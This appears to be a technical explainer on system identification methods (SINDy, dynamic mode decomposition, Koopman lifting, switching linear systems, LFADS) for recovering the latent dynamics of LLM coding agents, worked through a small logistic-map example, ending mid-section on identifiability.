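# System identification methods for recovering the latent dynamics of AI agents

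## What an agent's internal state is, and what system identification tries to recover

System identification is building a mathematical model of a changing system from recordings of its inputs and outputs. Ljung's *Perspectives on System Identification* places it at the interface between real applications and the mathematics of control theory. An engineer who wants to regulate a building's temperature, for example, can log the heater's power and the thermometer's reading for a week, then fit an equation that predicts the reading from the power. The building also has variables that nobody logs, such as the heat in its walls. The rule for how these unobserved variables change is the system's *latent dynamics*, and recovering it from indirect measurements is a large part of system identification.

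In 2025 and 2026, several research groups applied the idea to large language models, and then to AI agents, which are language models that work in a loop with tools such as a command line. They hope that a fairly small set of equations can describe how the model's internal state changes over a long task.

### One episode of a coding agent

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to find out why a shop's checkout page adds tax twice. The model writes a command to print the file containing the price calculation. A program around the model, the harness, runs the command and appends the file's contents to the text the model has already received. The model writes an edit, and the harness applies it. The model then writes a command to run the tests. One test fails, the harness appends the error message, and the model edits the file again. The tests pass on the second run, and the model writes a short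 note to the user and stops. The complete attempt is an *agent episode*, and each cycle in which the model receives feedback and responds is a *turn*.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, documents such a loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Bolin uses "turn" for everything between a user's message and the agent's final reply, which can include many of the cycles just described. The harness normally adds text only at the end, so the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in one turn and so exhaust the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can process at once. Codex then compacts the conversation by replacing the history with a shorter list of items that represents it.

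### Tokens, layers and the cache

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each token starts out as a vector, and every layer reads that vector and adds something to it. The running sum is the *residual stream*. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) gives the vector's typical length as 1,000 to 10,000 numbers. The model's *activations* are these numbers and everything else the network computes.

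One part of each layer processes each token separately, and the other part, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. Attention compares a "query" computed from the current token's vector with a "key" for each earlier token, turns the match scores into weights, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the earlier tokens' "values". After the last layer, the model converts the newest token's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software samples one token from those probabilities, appends it to the sequence, and repeats the computation.

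Because a token can attend only to what comes before it, the keys and values of old tokens never change. The software that runs the model therefore stores them in the key–value (KV) cache instead of recomputing them. The cache adds no information, because every key and value is a function of the residual stream at its layer. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) formalises this point.

### The state-space equations

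System identification usually writes a system in two lines:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) + noise

y(t) = g(x(t))

Here x is the *state*. MIT's *Topic 5 addendum* (2010), a set of lecture slides on signals and systems, defines the state at a given moment as the information needed, together with future inputs, to predict the output from then on. Anything that meets this definition counts as a state, and a system can have many. In a coding agent, the symbols could stand for the following.

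| Symbol | Role | Possible meaning in a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| x(t) | State | The KV cache, the whole text so far, or a few numbers that summarise the activations |
| u(t) | Input | File contents, test results, messages from the user |
| f | Rule of change | The transformer's own computation, or a small fitted equation |
| y(t) | Recorded output | The words and commands the model writes, or an activation vector |
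| g | Readout | The step from the state to whatever the researcher records |
| noise | Unpredicted change | The random draw of tokens, plus whatever a small state leaves out |

The tokens that the model writes fit awkwardly into this scheme. Krishnamurthy treats each drawn token as an action applied to the cache, which makes the cache update deterministic. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics...* (Pakniyat, 2026) treats the draw as internal randomness and describes generation as an uncontrolled process. Both treatments are legitimate, but they define different prediction problems. Predicting the state is easier when the fitted model receives the agent's next words as input than when it must forecast the state before those words exist.

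### Exact equations exist, and they are too large

In most applications, f is unknown and the state cannot be measured directly. *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025), a survey of the field, lists the usual workarounds: estimate the state, give the fitted model its own internal state, or use only inputs and outputs. A language model's weights, however, define f completely, and a researcher who has them can record every activation.

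Pakniyat proves that the KV cache is an exact state. Given the cache and one new token, one fixed rule produces the next cache, and another produces the same next-token probabilities as reprocessing the entire text. The text so far is also a state, because the text and the weights determine the cache. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (2025) points out that control engineers have long used past inputs and outputs in the same way, since enough of them together can serve as the state.

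The trouble with using the cache as the state is its size. In GPT-2-small, an early and tiny language model that Pakniyat uses as the running example, each token adds a key and a value of 64 numbers each for each of 12 attention heads in each of 12 layers. This comes to 18,432 numbers per token, or nearly 19 million when the 1,024-token window is full. Krishnamurthy puts a typical context length today at about 100,000 tokens and says a cache can reach several gigabytes. *Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models* (2026) observes that the cache also grows with every token, so it breaks the usual requirement that a state have a fixed size.

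Exact results at this scale can be true but of little use for understanding an agent. For instance, Pakniyat proves that a model which always picks the most likely token, and receives no outside text, must eventually fall into a repeating loop, because the number of possible contexts is finite. For GPT-2-small that number has more than 4,800 digits, so the theorem gives no practical idea of when the loop would start.

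System identification therefore tries to recover a much smaller description that still predicts, made up of a short vector z, computed from the activations, and a rule F such that z(t+1) is approximately F(z(t), u(t)). This is demanding because F may use only z and u. If the next value of z depends heavily on details of the cache that z omits, F can't predict it accurately, however well z summarises the present. A gas is the standard example of a reduction that works, because its pressure, volume and temperature obey a simple law that doesn't require tracking the molecules.

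Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, draw this analogy explicitly. They consider it impractical to model vectors with more than 2,000 dimensions in full, so they project them onto 40. To justify this, they assume that changes outside those 40 dimensions barely alter the systematic part of the motion inside them. This assumption about the model does not follow from the transformer's equations.

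### Why one activation vector may not be a complete state

The residual-stream vector of the newest token is an obvious candidate for a small state, but it can omit information that the model uses later. The vector has a fixed length and is easy to record, and the model computes its next-token probabilities from the final-layer version. However, when the model processes the next token, attention also gives it access to the keys and values of all earlier tokens. In the checkout example, the model may see the name of a tax function on its first turn and use it again on its sixth. The vector at the end of the fifth turn need not contain that name in any form, because the model can retrieve it from the cache.

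Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, state what a single vector would have to achieve. They call a summary b(t) of the text so far a *belief state* if, for every bounded function φ of the tokens still to come,

E[φ(future) | b(t)] = E[φ(future) | all tokens up to t].

Someone who knows only b(t) can predict the future as well as someone who has the whole text so far. Ordinary training rewards a model for predicting the next token, which is less demanding. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) illustrates the difference with a toy source that has three hidden states and emits zeros and ones. An observer who has seen nothing, one who has seen a 1 and then a 0, and one who has seen a 0 and then a 1 all make the same prediction for the next symbol. But they hold different beliefs about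 the source, and those differences affect their predictions of later symbols.

Teoh and colleagues trace the problem to attention. Because a transformer can look back at earlier tokens, training does not push it to compress its history into one vector at each step, as it would with a recurrent network, which carries forward only a fixed-size memory. They add a second training objective, in which a small auxiliary network must predict the next final-layer vector from the current one and the next token. They prove that if a model meets both objectives perfectly, its final-layer vectors are belief states. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) adopts the same objective for the same reason. An ordinary model's final-layer vector may still carry most of what matters, but a researcher who treats it as the state is making an assumption that needs testing.

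### Four clocks

The t in the equations can count at least four different things, and results on one clock do not carry over to another.

On the layer clock, time runs from the bottom of the network to the top, and the text stays fixed. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) recorded the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B at two points in each of its 32 layers, which gave a 64-step path for the last token of each text. Every path has the same length, and the update rule changes at each step because each layer has its own weights.

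*Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) calls these paths across layers "vertical" and contrasts them with "horizontal" ones, which follow the newest token's vector at a fixed layer as the model generates text. Horizontal paths run on the token clock and use the same weights at every step, which is closer to what an engineer would expect of a dynamical system. Pakniyat complains that control theorists routinely conflate the two. The distinction matters for an agent because a vector that settles down across layers does not show whether the agent is settling into a habit across an episode.

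Carson and Reisizadeh treat each sentence as one time step because many token steps reflect only grammar. They take the final-layer vector at each sentence boundary and report that the jumps between sentences are far larger than those between tokens. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) also uses one step per sentence of the model's written reasoning, taking the vector at the sentence's last token.

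The turn clock is the natural one for an agent. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Divergence*, record one vector per turn, at the last token of the user's input and before the model acts, from a single intermediate layer. *REVEAL* (2026) describes a finer scheme with four reading points around each cycle: the end of the previous response, the end of the new input, and the first and last words of the new response. The change that the feedback causes can then be separate from the change that comes with the model's own writing. (The vectors in *REVEAL* come from an observer model that replays another agent's transcript, so they are a stand-in for the agent's own activations.)

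A coarser clock yields less data. An episode of 60 turns, with 300 written tokens in each, has 18,000 steps on the token clock and only 60 on the turn clock.

### Tool output as a jump

Equations for smooth or steady change are a poor fit for an agent whose context gains 2,000 tokens of error messages at once when a test finishes. Control theory describes this kind of behavior with a *hybrid system*, which follows one rule for a while, then jumps or switches to another. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes similar effects in the control loop, where tool use adds delay, choosing among strategies produces switching, and an agent that restructures itself has hybrid dynamics.

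Pakniyat's framework, from October 2026, applies the category to the language model itself, with two modes: generation and tool execution. In the checkout example, the model writes tokens one at a time until it completes a request to run the tests. Its context has reached what Pakniyat calls a switching manifold, the set of contexts that trigger a tool. Generation stops while the tests run outside the model, for however long they take. A "jump map" then adds their encoded output to the context, and generation resumes with the same weights. In addition to the layer and token clocks, the framework has a third index that counts these switches, which happen at irregular and unpredictable times.

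The tool's output depends on the state of the environment as well as on the command. The same test fails before the second edit and passes after it because the file on disk has changed. The cache is therefore an exact state of the language model but not of the agent and its environment together, and an equation for the cache alone cannot predict what the next tool call will return. Compaction causes another kind of jump in the state. When text exceeds the context window, Pakniyat's model drops the oldest tokens, whereas Codex rewrites the history into a shorter one, so a fitted model of a long episode would have to account for a state that is partly replaced midway.

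Pakniyat also sketches how an episode might be described very compactly, with a single number for the error in each successive claim the model makes. If each claim has at least a probability α of being wrong when all earlier claims were correct, then the chance that the first M claims are all correct is at most (1 − α)^M. With α at 1% and 100 claims, that is about 37%. The bound does not apply to the final result, because an agent can correct its mistakes. Estimating such quantities for particular models and tasks is a system identification problem, which Pakniyat leaves to future work.

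### What people want the description for

Liang and colleagues want to find the turn at which drift begins, and to find it early enough to intervene. They argue that as an episode's text accumulates, it can disturb the model's representation of the user's original request. Carson and Reisizadeh also hope to predict failures, and to simulate reasoning with little compute, without running the full model. They also look for *regimes*, stretches during which one fixed rule applies before the system switches to another. The central hypothesis of *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* is that a model's reasoning moves among a small number of persistent regimes, and that the current regime governs how the activations change next. A related idea is the *attractor*, a set of states towards which a system moves and near which it stays. For example, an agent that keeps retrying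 the same broken command might be in an attractor.

Length is also a problem, since few people will read a log with hundreds of tool calls, and fewer will read thousands of such logs. A few variables that tracked the course of an episode would help a supervisor see where to look. Mechanistic interpretability, by contrast, mostly uses a network's features and circuits to explain how it computes a particular output.

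These uses place different requirements on a fitted model, regardless of the fitting method. A drift alarm could work with forecasts only a turn or two ahead, and its variables need not be interpretable. Claims about regimes or attractors require a rule that holds over many steps and across episodes. A summary that replaces reading the log requires a small number of variables that a person can interpret.

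## How the main methods fit equations to trajectories

To find the rule F, a researcher needs a trajectory, which is a list of states in time order, and a set of candidate rules with adjustable coefficients. A fitting procedure searches for the coefficients with which the rule best predicts each state from the one before it. The four families of methods in common use differ mainly in whether they represent F as a short formula, a single matrix, several matrices with switching between them, or a neural network.

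One small example is enough to show how all four behave. Suppose the state of a system is a single number, and four successive recordings of it are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6. The rule that produced them is

x(t+1) = 2.5x(t) − 2.5x(t)²

In this example, the data come from the logistic map, a textbook model of a population whose growth slows as it becomes crowded. The researcher does not know the rule and has only three transitions: 0.2 → 0.4, 0.4 → 0.6 and 0.6 → 0.6.

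### Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics

*Discovering governing equations from data* (Brunton, Proctor and Kutz, 2015) introduced sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics, or SINDy. The method relies on the equations of many physical systems having only a few terms. The researcher writes down a library of candidate terms, and a regression finds the few needed to fit the data.

With the library {x, x²}, the candidate rule for the example is x(t+1) = ax(t) + bx(t)², and the first two transitions give two equations:

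0.4 = 0.2a + 0.04b

0.6 = 0.4a + 0.16b

Subtracting twice the first equation from the second leaves −0.2 = 0.08b, so b = −2.5 and a = 2.5, which are exactly the true coefficients. But two equations in two unknowns nearly always have an exact solution, so the perfect fit is no evidence that the library was good. The third transition does provide evidence, because the calculation did not use it and the fitted equation still predicts it correctly (2.5 × 0.6 − 2.5 × 0.36 = 0.6).

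A real recording has many more transitions than unknowns, and noise ensures that no coefficients satisfy all the equations. Least squares then finds the coefficients with the smallest total squared error. In matrix form, the problem is

X′ ≈ Θ(X) Ξ

Each row of X is the state at one time step, and the same row of X′ is the state one step later. Each column of Θ(X) is one library term, evaluated at every step, and Ξ contains the coefficients. For a system that changes continuously, such as a swinging pendulum, the left-hand side is the rate of change of the state instead of its next value.

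Noise also gives almost every term in the library a small coefficient, even terms unrelated to the system. SINDy therefore sets every coefficient below a cutoff to zero, refits the remaining terms, and repeats both steps until the set of remaining terms stops changing. To choose the cutoff, Brunton and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy on held-out data against the number of terms. The curve usually has an elbow, beyond which extra terms add little accuracy.

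SINDy's best-known demonstration uses the Lorenz system, a simplified three-equation model of atmospheric convection. Its solutions are chaotic, meaning that tiny differences between starting points grow exponentially. The library contained every product of the three variables up to fifth order, which gave 56 terms per equation and 168 possible coefficients. SINDy kept the correct seven and estimated them to within 0.03%. In the same paper, SINDy also recovered the logistic map from noisy data at ten growth rates, including 2.5.

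SINDy outputs a formula that a person can read, which is its main attraction for anyone who hopes to replace a long agent log with a few variables. The main choice to make in advance is the library, which grows quickly with the number of variables. A library of all products up to third order has 286 terms for 10 variables and 12,341 for 40, the number of dimensions Carson and Reisizadeh kept. A typical residual-stream vector has about 4,000 numbers, for which products up to second order alone give about 8 million terms. A large library can cause problems even when data are plentiful. Brunton and colleagues found that SINDy identified a simple linear system correctly with terms up to third order, but that adding fourth- and fifth-order terms made the answer ambiguous, because combinations of them could approximate the true solution. They suggest adding higher orders gradually.

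The library of candidate terms can include known inputs as extra variables. For a coding agent, one term could be the state multiplied by an indicator for a failed test, which would allow a failure to change how the state evolves as well as the state itself.

The example also shows why a longer recording may not help. Once the system reaches 0.6 it stays there, and every further transition gives the same equation, a + 0.6b = 1. The true coefficients satisfy this equation, but so do a = 1 and b = 0, with which the state never changes, and a = 4 and b = −5, with which the slightest disturbance would drive the system away from 0.6. Data recorded at rest fit all three rules equally well, so they cannot show that 0.6 is an attractor.

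Brunton and colleagues applied SINDy to a simulation of fluid flowing past a cylinder, where the flow settles into a regular oscillation. They first reduced the simulation's 292,500 variables to three. SINDy found quadratic equations, as the physics requires, when the data included the approach to the oscillation, but it found incorrect cubic equations when the data covered only the oscillation itself. An agent that spends forty turns retrying the same command may produce similarly uninformative data.

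A straightforward way to check a SINDy model is to refit it on different parts of the data and see whether the same terms remain, with similar coefficients. With little data, the coefficients may be unstable. If the second number in the example had been misread as 0.41, the first two transitions would have given coefficients of 2.61 and −2.79.

### Learning the coordinates as well

SINDy works only if the equations are short in the variables the researcher has. There is no reason to expect this of raw activations, any more than of the pixels in a video of a pendulum. Champion, Lusch and colleagues (2019), in *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations*, therefore combine SINDy with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. The encoder computes z = φ(x), the decoder computes x ≈ ψ(z), and SINDy looks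 for a short equation for z. Training minimises a sum of four terms:

reconstruction error + λ₁ × (error in the rate of change of x) + λ₂ × (error in the rate of change of z) + λ₃ × (total size of the coefficients)

An autoencoder trained only on reconstruction may find compact coordinates with complicated dynamics. The two middle terms push it towards coordinates whose changes SINDy can predict. The reconstruction term is still necessary because without it the encoder could make z's changes easy to predict by shrinking z almost to zero. The last term favours equations with few terms, and the training procedure also sets small coefficients to zero at regular intervals.

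The user now has more to choose: the number of coordinates, the library, the three weights, the cutoff and the design of the networks. The results can also vary from run to run. On simulated video of a pendulum, Champion and colleagues trained the system ten times, and five of the runs found the correct equation. With the Lorenz system hidden in 128 measured variables, the method found an equation with the right number of terms, seven, but it did not look like the Lorenz equations until they changed variables by hand. (Whether a recording can determine the coordinates uniquely is a question of identifiability, and it affects every method that learns its own.)

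The method also needs nearly noise-free data, because estimating the rate of change of x amplifies any noise in x. *A Robust SINDy Autoencoder for Noisy Dynamical System Identification* (2026) adds a network that separates noise from signal. Champion and colleagues mention a simpler remedy, which is to fit the next state directly instead of estimating rates of change. This suits language models because tokens and turns already come in discrete steps.

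### Dynamic mode decomposition

Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) comes from fluid dynamics and assumes that one fixed matrix A turns each state into the next:

x(t+1) ≈ A x(t)

Least squares again supplies A. DMD is in effect SINDy with a library that contains only the state variables themselves and with no thresholding. In the example A is a single number,

(0.2 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.6) / (0.2² + 0.4² + 0.6²) = 0.68 / 0.56 ≈ 1.21

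The fitted rule predicts that the state will grow by 21% at every step forever, although the system has already settled. Multiplying the state by a fixed number at each step can produce only growth, decay, or an unchanging value, with or without a sign flip each time. Adding a constant term to the fit gives x(t+1) = 0.333 + 0.5x(t), which settles, but at 0.667 instead of 0.6.

For a state with many variables, the useful output is usually the eigenvalues of A. Each eigenvalue λ belongs to a mode, a pattern across the variables that A multiplies by λ at each step. The pattern fades if |λ| is less than 1 and grows if |λ| is greater than 1. Complex eigenvalues produce oscillation. Researchers can also use the eigenvalues to calculate how long a disturbance lasts. For example, a pattern with an eigenvalue of 0.9 shrinks by half in about 6.6 steps.

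A full matrix for a state of 4,000 numbers has 16 million entries, and an episode of 60 turns supplies only 59 transitions. With so few transitions some matrix will almost always reproduce every one of them exactly, even if the vectors are random. DMD avoids this by first compressing the data. Brunton, Brunton and colleagues (2016), in *Chaos as an Intermittently Forced Linear System*, set out the usual steps:

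1. Apply a singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that account for most of the variation, and keep the first r of them.
2. Compute the small r × r matrix that best advances the data within those directions.
3. Find the eigenvalues of the small matrix.
4. Translate its eigenvectors back into patterns across the original variables.

The number r is the most important choice. It must be small compared with the number of transitions, but step 1 discards directions with little variation, and these may still affect what happens next.

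A linear rule can be accurate in a limited area even when the full rule is curved. Near 0.6, the logistic rule roughly halves any deviation and reverses its sign, so a state of 0.62 goes to 0.589. If the researcher nudged the system a little, recorded its return and measured each state relative to 0.6, DMD would give an eigenvalue close to the correct value of −0.5. The fitted model would not describe the behaviour near zero, where the logistic rule multiplies small values by almost 2.5.

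### The Koopman operator, lifting and delays

A nonlinear rule can become linear if the researcher follows enough functions of the state instead of the state itself. Bernard Koopman described the idea in 1931. Let g be any measurement, such as x or x². The Koopman operator K turns it into a forecast of its own next value:

(Kg)(x) = g(F(x))

*Deeptime* (Hoffmann, Scherer and colleagues, 2021), a software library for fitting such models, defines K for systems with random changes: K turns a measurement g into its expected value after a chosen lag. The forecast of a sum of two measurements is the sum of their forecasts, so K is linear however complicated F may be. However, K acts on infinitely many possible measurements, and a computer needs a finite list.

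The practical version, extended DMD, "lifts" the state by appending chosen functions of it and then fits an ordinary matrix to the longer vector. Adding x² to the example shows the difficulty. Squaring the rule gives

x(t+1)² = 6.25x² − 12.5x³ + 6.25x⁴

Predicting x² requires adding x³ and x⁴ to the list, and predicting those requires powers up to the eighth, so the list never ends. Choosing better functions would not solve this. Brunton and colleagues point out that no finite linear model can contain the state itself and be exact for a system with more than one isolated resting point, because a finite linear system can have at most one. The logistic rule has two, at 0 and 0.6. A finite Koopman model of such a system is therefore either an approximation or valid only in the region around one resting point. If agents have several attractors, the same limit applies to any single linear model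 of their activations.

Researchers can also extend the state with delay coordinates, by stacking the present measurement with earlier ones. Takens's embedding theorem shows that, under certain conditions, enough delayed copies of a single measurement recover the system's attractor up to a smooth distortion. For a language model, earlier vectors may supply information that the newest token's vector omits, such as the function name that the checkout agent saw on its first turn, but only if one of the recorded vectors contains it.

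Delays use up data quickly. Fitting x(t+1) = ax(t) + bx(t−1) to the example gives x(t+1) = 3x(t) − 3x(t−1), which reproduces both available transitions exactly but predicts 0 for the fifth number, when the true value is 0.6.

A linear model in delay coordinates cannot capture chaos, so Brunton and colleagues add a force to it. They fit the linear model to the leading coordinates and treat a smaller coordinate, also taken from the recording, as an outside force on them. In the Lorenz system, whose attractor has two lobes, bursts of this force come shortly before the state switches lobes. The method could therefore suit an early-warning system, but the model cannot run on its own because it contains no rule for the force.

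All of these methods require the user to choose the functions or delays, the number of directions to keep, and the lag. A useful check is to refit the model with twice the lag. If the state is complete and the rule is linear, each eigenvalue should be squared, so 0.9 should become 0.81. A clear mismatch means noise, missing variables or nonlinearity is distorting the fit.

### Switching linear dynamical systems

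If one matrix is too simple, several may be enough. A switching linear dynamical system has K regimes, each with its own linear rule, and at every step it is in exactly one of them:

P(k(t+1) = j | k(t) = i) = Pᵢⱼ

x(t+1) = Aₖ x(t) + bₖ + noise, where k = k(t+1)

y(t) = C x(t) + noise

The first line is the transition matrix, which gives the probability of moving from regime i to regime j. The second is the linear rule for the current regime, and the third connects the state to what the researcher records. For an agent, the second line can include a term, Bₖ u(t), for tool output. Without it, a large jump caused by a long error message might look like a change of regime.

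The researcher sees neither the regimes nor their rules. If the regimes were known, finding the rules would be a matter of ordinary regression, and if the rules were known, it would be easy to work out which regime best explains each step. Expectation-maximisation alternates between the two problems. When the researcher records x directly, it goes as follows:

1. Start with a guess at the rules and the transition matrix.
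2. Use the whole recording to calculate the probability of each regime at each step.
3. Refit each rule by least squares, weighting every step by the probability that the rule's regime was active. A step that is 80% likely to belong to regime 1 and 20% to regime 2 counts four times as much in the first regression as in the second.
4. Re-estimate the transition matrix from the expected number of moves between each pair of regimes.
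5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the fit stops improving.

No round can make the fit worse, but the procedure may stop at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. Researchers therefore run it from many starting guesses. The problem is harder when x is also hidden, because the estimate of x then depends on the entire sequence of past regimes. Three regimes over 60 turns allow about 4 × 10²⁸ sequences, so practical methods approximate step 2.

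The regimes on their own form a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved chain of discrete states produces the recorded data. Hoffmann and colleagues describe such models as more expressive than chains with visible states, but harder to estimate. Discrete chains of this kind are closely related to the automata that some researchers fit to agents' actions. A switching model produces a timeline labelled with the probability of each regime at each step, and a matrix for each regime with eigenvalues like those in DMD.

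This output is appealing because people already describe agents as exploring, editing or being stuck, but the switches in a fitted model need not correspond to any event in the system. In the example, two regimes fit the four numbers perfectly, with "add 0.2" for the first two transitions and then "stay where you are". The fitted model switches at 0.6, although the system followed the same rule throughout. This happens because a switching model approximates a curve with straight pieces, and a switch is just where two pieces join.

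The main choices are the number of regimes, the number of hidden variables and the time step. Adding regimes never worsens the best possible fit to the training data, so the number should be chosen by performance on held-back episodes. Repeated runs should find the same boundaries between regimes. The transition matrix shows whether regimes last long enough to be meaningful. A regime with a 90% chance of continuing at each step lasts 10 steps on average, while one with a 30% chance lasts about 1.4 and hardly counts as a regime. The most informative comparison is with a single nonlinear rule. If that rule predicts held-back data equally well, the regimes are a convenient description and the evidence for real switching is weak.

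### LFADS and other recurrent networks

The most flexible choice for F is a neural network. A recurrent network computes its new state from its previous state and the current input, so with suitable weights it can approximate almost any dynamical system. Researchers train it to reproduce a recording and then study the network in place of the original system. They can look for its resting points, disturb it, or run it from new starting states as often as they like.

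Sussillo, Abbott and colleagues (2016), in *LFADS*, which stands for Latent Factor Analysis via Dynamical Systems, developed a widely used version for recordings of brain cells. Its core is a recurrent network called the generator:

g(t) = RNN(g(t−1), u(t))

f(t) = W g(t)

r(t) = exp(V f(t))

Here g is the generator's state, u is an input, and f is a small set of factors that summarise the activity. The last line converts the factors into a firing rate for each cell, and the model treats the recorded spikes as random draws at those rates. Only the spike-count distribution explicitly ties the method to neuroscience. Sussillo and colleagues note that replacing it with a Gaussian distribution would make the method applicable to all kinds of time series, which would include activations.

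The generator needs a starting state and inputs, and neither is in the recording. An encoder network processes the whole trial, forwards and backwards, and estimates the starting state, g(0). A controller network produces an input at every step from a second encoding of the trial and the generator's latest factors. Training maximises the probability of the recorded spikes minus two penalties, one for starting states and one for inputs that stray from a simple default distribution. The input penalty is meant to limit the controller's inputs to times when the generator cannot reproduce the data alone.

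Sussillo and colleagues tested this on a simulated chaotic network of 50 units that received one sharp pulse at a random moment in each trial. In the vast majority of trials, the largest inferred input occurred close to the time of the pulse. When they made the network more strongly chaotic, LFADS still found most of the pulses, but it also inferred inputs when there were none, to make up for dynamics the generator had failed to capture. They call the problem of separating dynamics from inputs ill-posed, meaning that the data alone do not determine the answer. How much of the activity LFADS attributes to each depends on the penalties.

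A researcher who studies an agent has an advantage here because the harness logs every tool result, so these inputs are known. Sussillo and colleagues describe how to feed known inputs to the generator but did not implement this. *BRAID* (2025) presents a method for neural data built around measured inputs. It also warns that the inputs LFADS infers depend on the future, because the encoder reads each trial in both directions. In an agent episode, an input inferred at turn 10 could reflect something that happened at turn 30. Standard LFADS therefore cannot be used to detect drift as it happens, and even its good reconstructions are not forecasts.

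Researchers choose several settings in advance, including the number of factors, the number of inputs, the size of the networks and the strength of each penalty. For the chaotic network without pulses, Sussillo and colleagues used 20 factors because 20 directions captured more than 95% of the variance. *BrainWideBench* (2026), a benchmark for models of brain recordings, tunes the penalties separately for each session and task. It also uses coordinated dropout, which corrupts random entries in the input and scores the reconstruction only on those entries. Otherwise the network could score well by copying its input to its output without learning any dynamics.

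The same danger is even greater with a recording as short as the example, because a network with hundreds of weights could reproduce its four numbers in countless ways that predict different later values. A simple check is to train several networks from different random starts. If they agree on held-back data but have different resting points, the recording did not determine the resting points.

### One-step prediction and free-running simulation

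All these models can make two kinds of forecast, and a good score on one does not guarantee a good score on the other. In one-step prediction, the model is given the true state at each step and forecasts only the next. In a free run, it is given only the true starting state and then builds on its own forecasts. With the fitted multiplier of 1.21, the one-step forecast of the fourth number is 1.21 × 0.6, or about 0.73. The free run starts at 0.2 and does not use the true 0.6, so its forecasts for the second, third and fourth numbers are about 0.24, 0.29 and 0.36.

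One-step prediction is easier than free-run simulation because the model is corrected with recorded data at every step. *A Bird's Eye View of Nonlinear System Identification* (2019) gives the example of an unstable model, whose error may be too small to notice after one step. In a free run, the errors accumulate and the output grows without bound. In *Nonlinear System Identification*, Schoukens and Ljung (2019) similarly warn that a model with good predictions "can fail completely" as a simulator.

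The models fitted to the example show how little a perfect one-step score can mean. The true fifth number is 0.6.

| Fitted rule | Largest one-step error on the transitions in the fit | Forecast of the fifth number from the true fourth | Free run from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x − 2.5x² | 0 | 0.6 | Settles at 0.6 |
| 1.21x | 0.16 | 0.73 | Grows without limit |
| 0.333 + 0.5x | 0.07 | 0.63 | Settles at 0.667 |
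| 3x(t) − 3x(t−1) | 0 | 0 | Oscillates ever more widely |
| "Add 0.2", then "stay" | 0 | 0.6 if it stays in the second regime | Depends on when the model switches |

Three of the five rules have no error at all on the data behind them, and only one of the three is the true rule. The rule with a delay fails at the first new step. (It also needs the third number for its forecast, since it uses two past values.)

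Measurements on physical systems show a similar gap. *Online system identification in a Duffing oscillator by free energy minimisation* (2020) compares one linear and two nonlinear models of an oscillator whose restoring force is not proportional to its displacement. The three models' one-step squared errors were about 0.00006 and differed by less than 2%. In free runs, the errors were about 0.001, roughly 17 times as large, and the best model led the worst by about 8%. Schoukens and Ljung modelled an oscillator of the same type and found that on two of their three tests, a linear model predicting one step at a time did as well as a nonlinear model running free. From those scores alone, a researcher might conclude that the linear model was just as good.

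The time step strongly affects one-step scores. Schoukens and Ljung note that even a very simple linear model often predicts well if the samples are close enough together, since little can change between them. If a quantity rises steadily from 0 to 1 over 1,000 steps, a forecast of "no change" is wrong by only 0.001 each time, and its R², the share of the variance that it predicts, is above 0.9999. Reports of one-step results for activations should therefore include the score for "no change" on the same data.

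Researchers still fit most models to one-step errors because these are easier to minimize. When the rule is a weighted sum of known terms, as in SINDy and DMD, least squares directly finds the single best set of weights. Fitting to free-run errors generally introduces many local minima. *Grammar-based Representation and Identification of Dynamical Systems* (2018) proposes a compromise in which the coefficients are estimated from one-step errors and the finished models are then compared on both one-step and free-run errors. Recurrent networks allow another compromise, called teacher forcing, in which the trainer feeds in recorded values to keep the network close to the data. A network that always receives these values in training may drift when it runs without them, so some training schemes supply them only occasionally.

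A free run can be too strict a test for models of chaotic systems. Brunton and colleagues recovered the Lorenz equations almost exactly, yet their simulated path eventually separated from the true one because any error grows exponentially in such a system. The fitted model still traced out the right attractor. It is therefore fairer to compare long-run properties, such as the shape of the attractor or the time spent in each part of it. Random token sampling has a similar effect in an agent, so a free run should predict the range of paths that repeated episodes take but cannot be expected to match any single one.

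Agents also make it harder to decide which inputs a model should receive during a free run. Researchers would normally supply the recorded tool results, because these come from outside the agent. But the results depend on the agent's commands, so an error message at turn 12 reveals something about what the agent did at turn 11 and helps correct the forecast. Without the results, the model would have to predict the files and tests as well as the agent. A good control is a second model that receives the same tool results but no starting state. Only an improvement over this control's forecasts can count as evidence that the fitted state carries information forward.

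## What can be recovered in principle

Different models may forecast equally well, even perfectly. *Identifiability* is whether unlimited data could determine a single model or only a family of equivalent ones. Extra assumptions or different experiments can sometimes make that family smaller, but a better algorithm for fitting the models cannot.

### One system in two sets of coordinates

Suppose two quantities decay independently:

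x₁(t+1) = 0.9x₁(t)

x₂(t+1) = 0.5x₂(t)

A second researcher studies the same system but measures z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₂. Substituting these into the equations gives

z₁(t+1) = 0.9z₁(t) − 0.4z₂(t)

z₂(t+1) = 0.5z₂(t)

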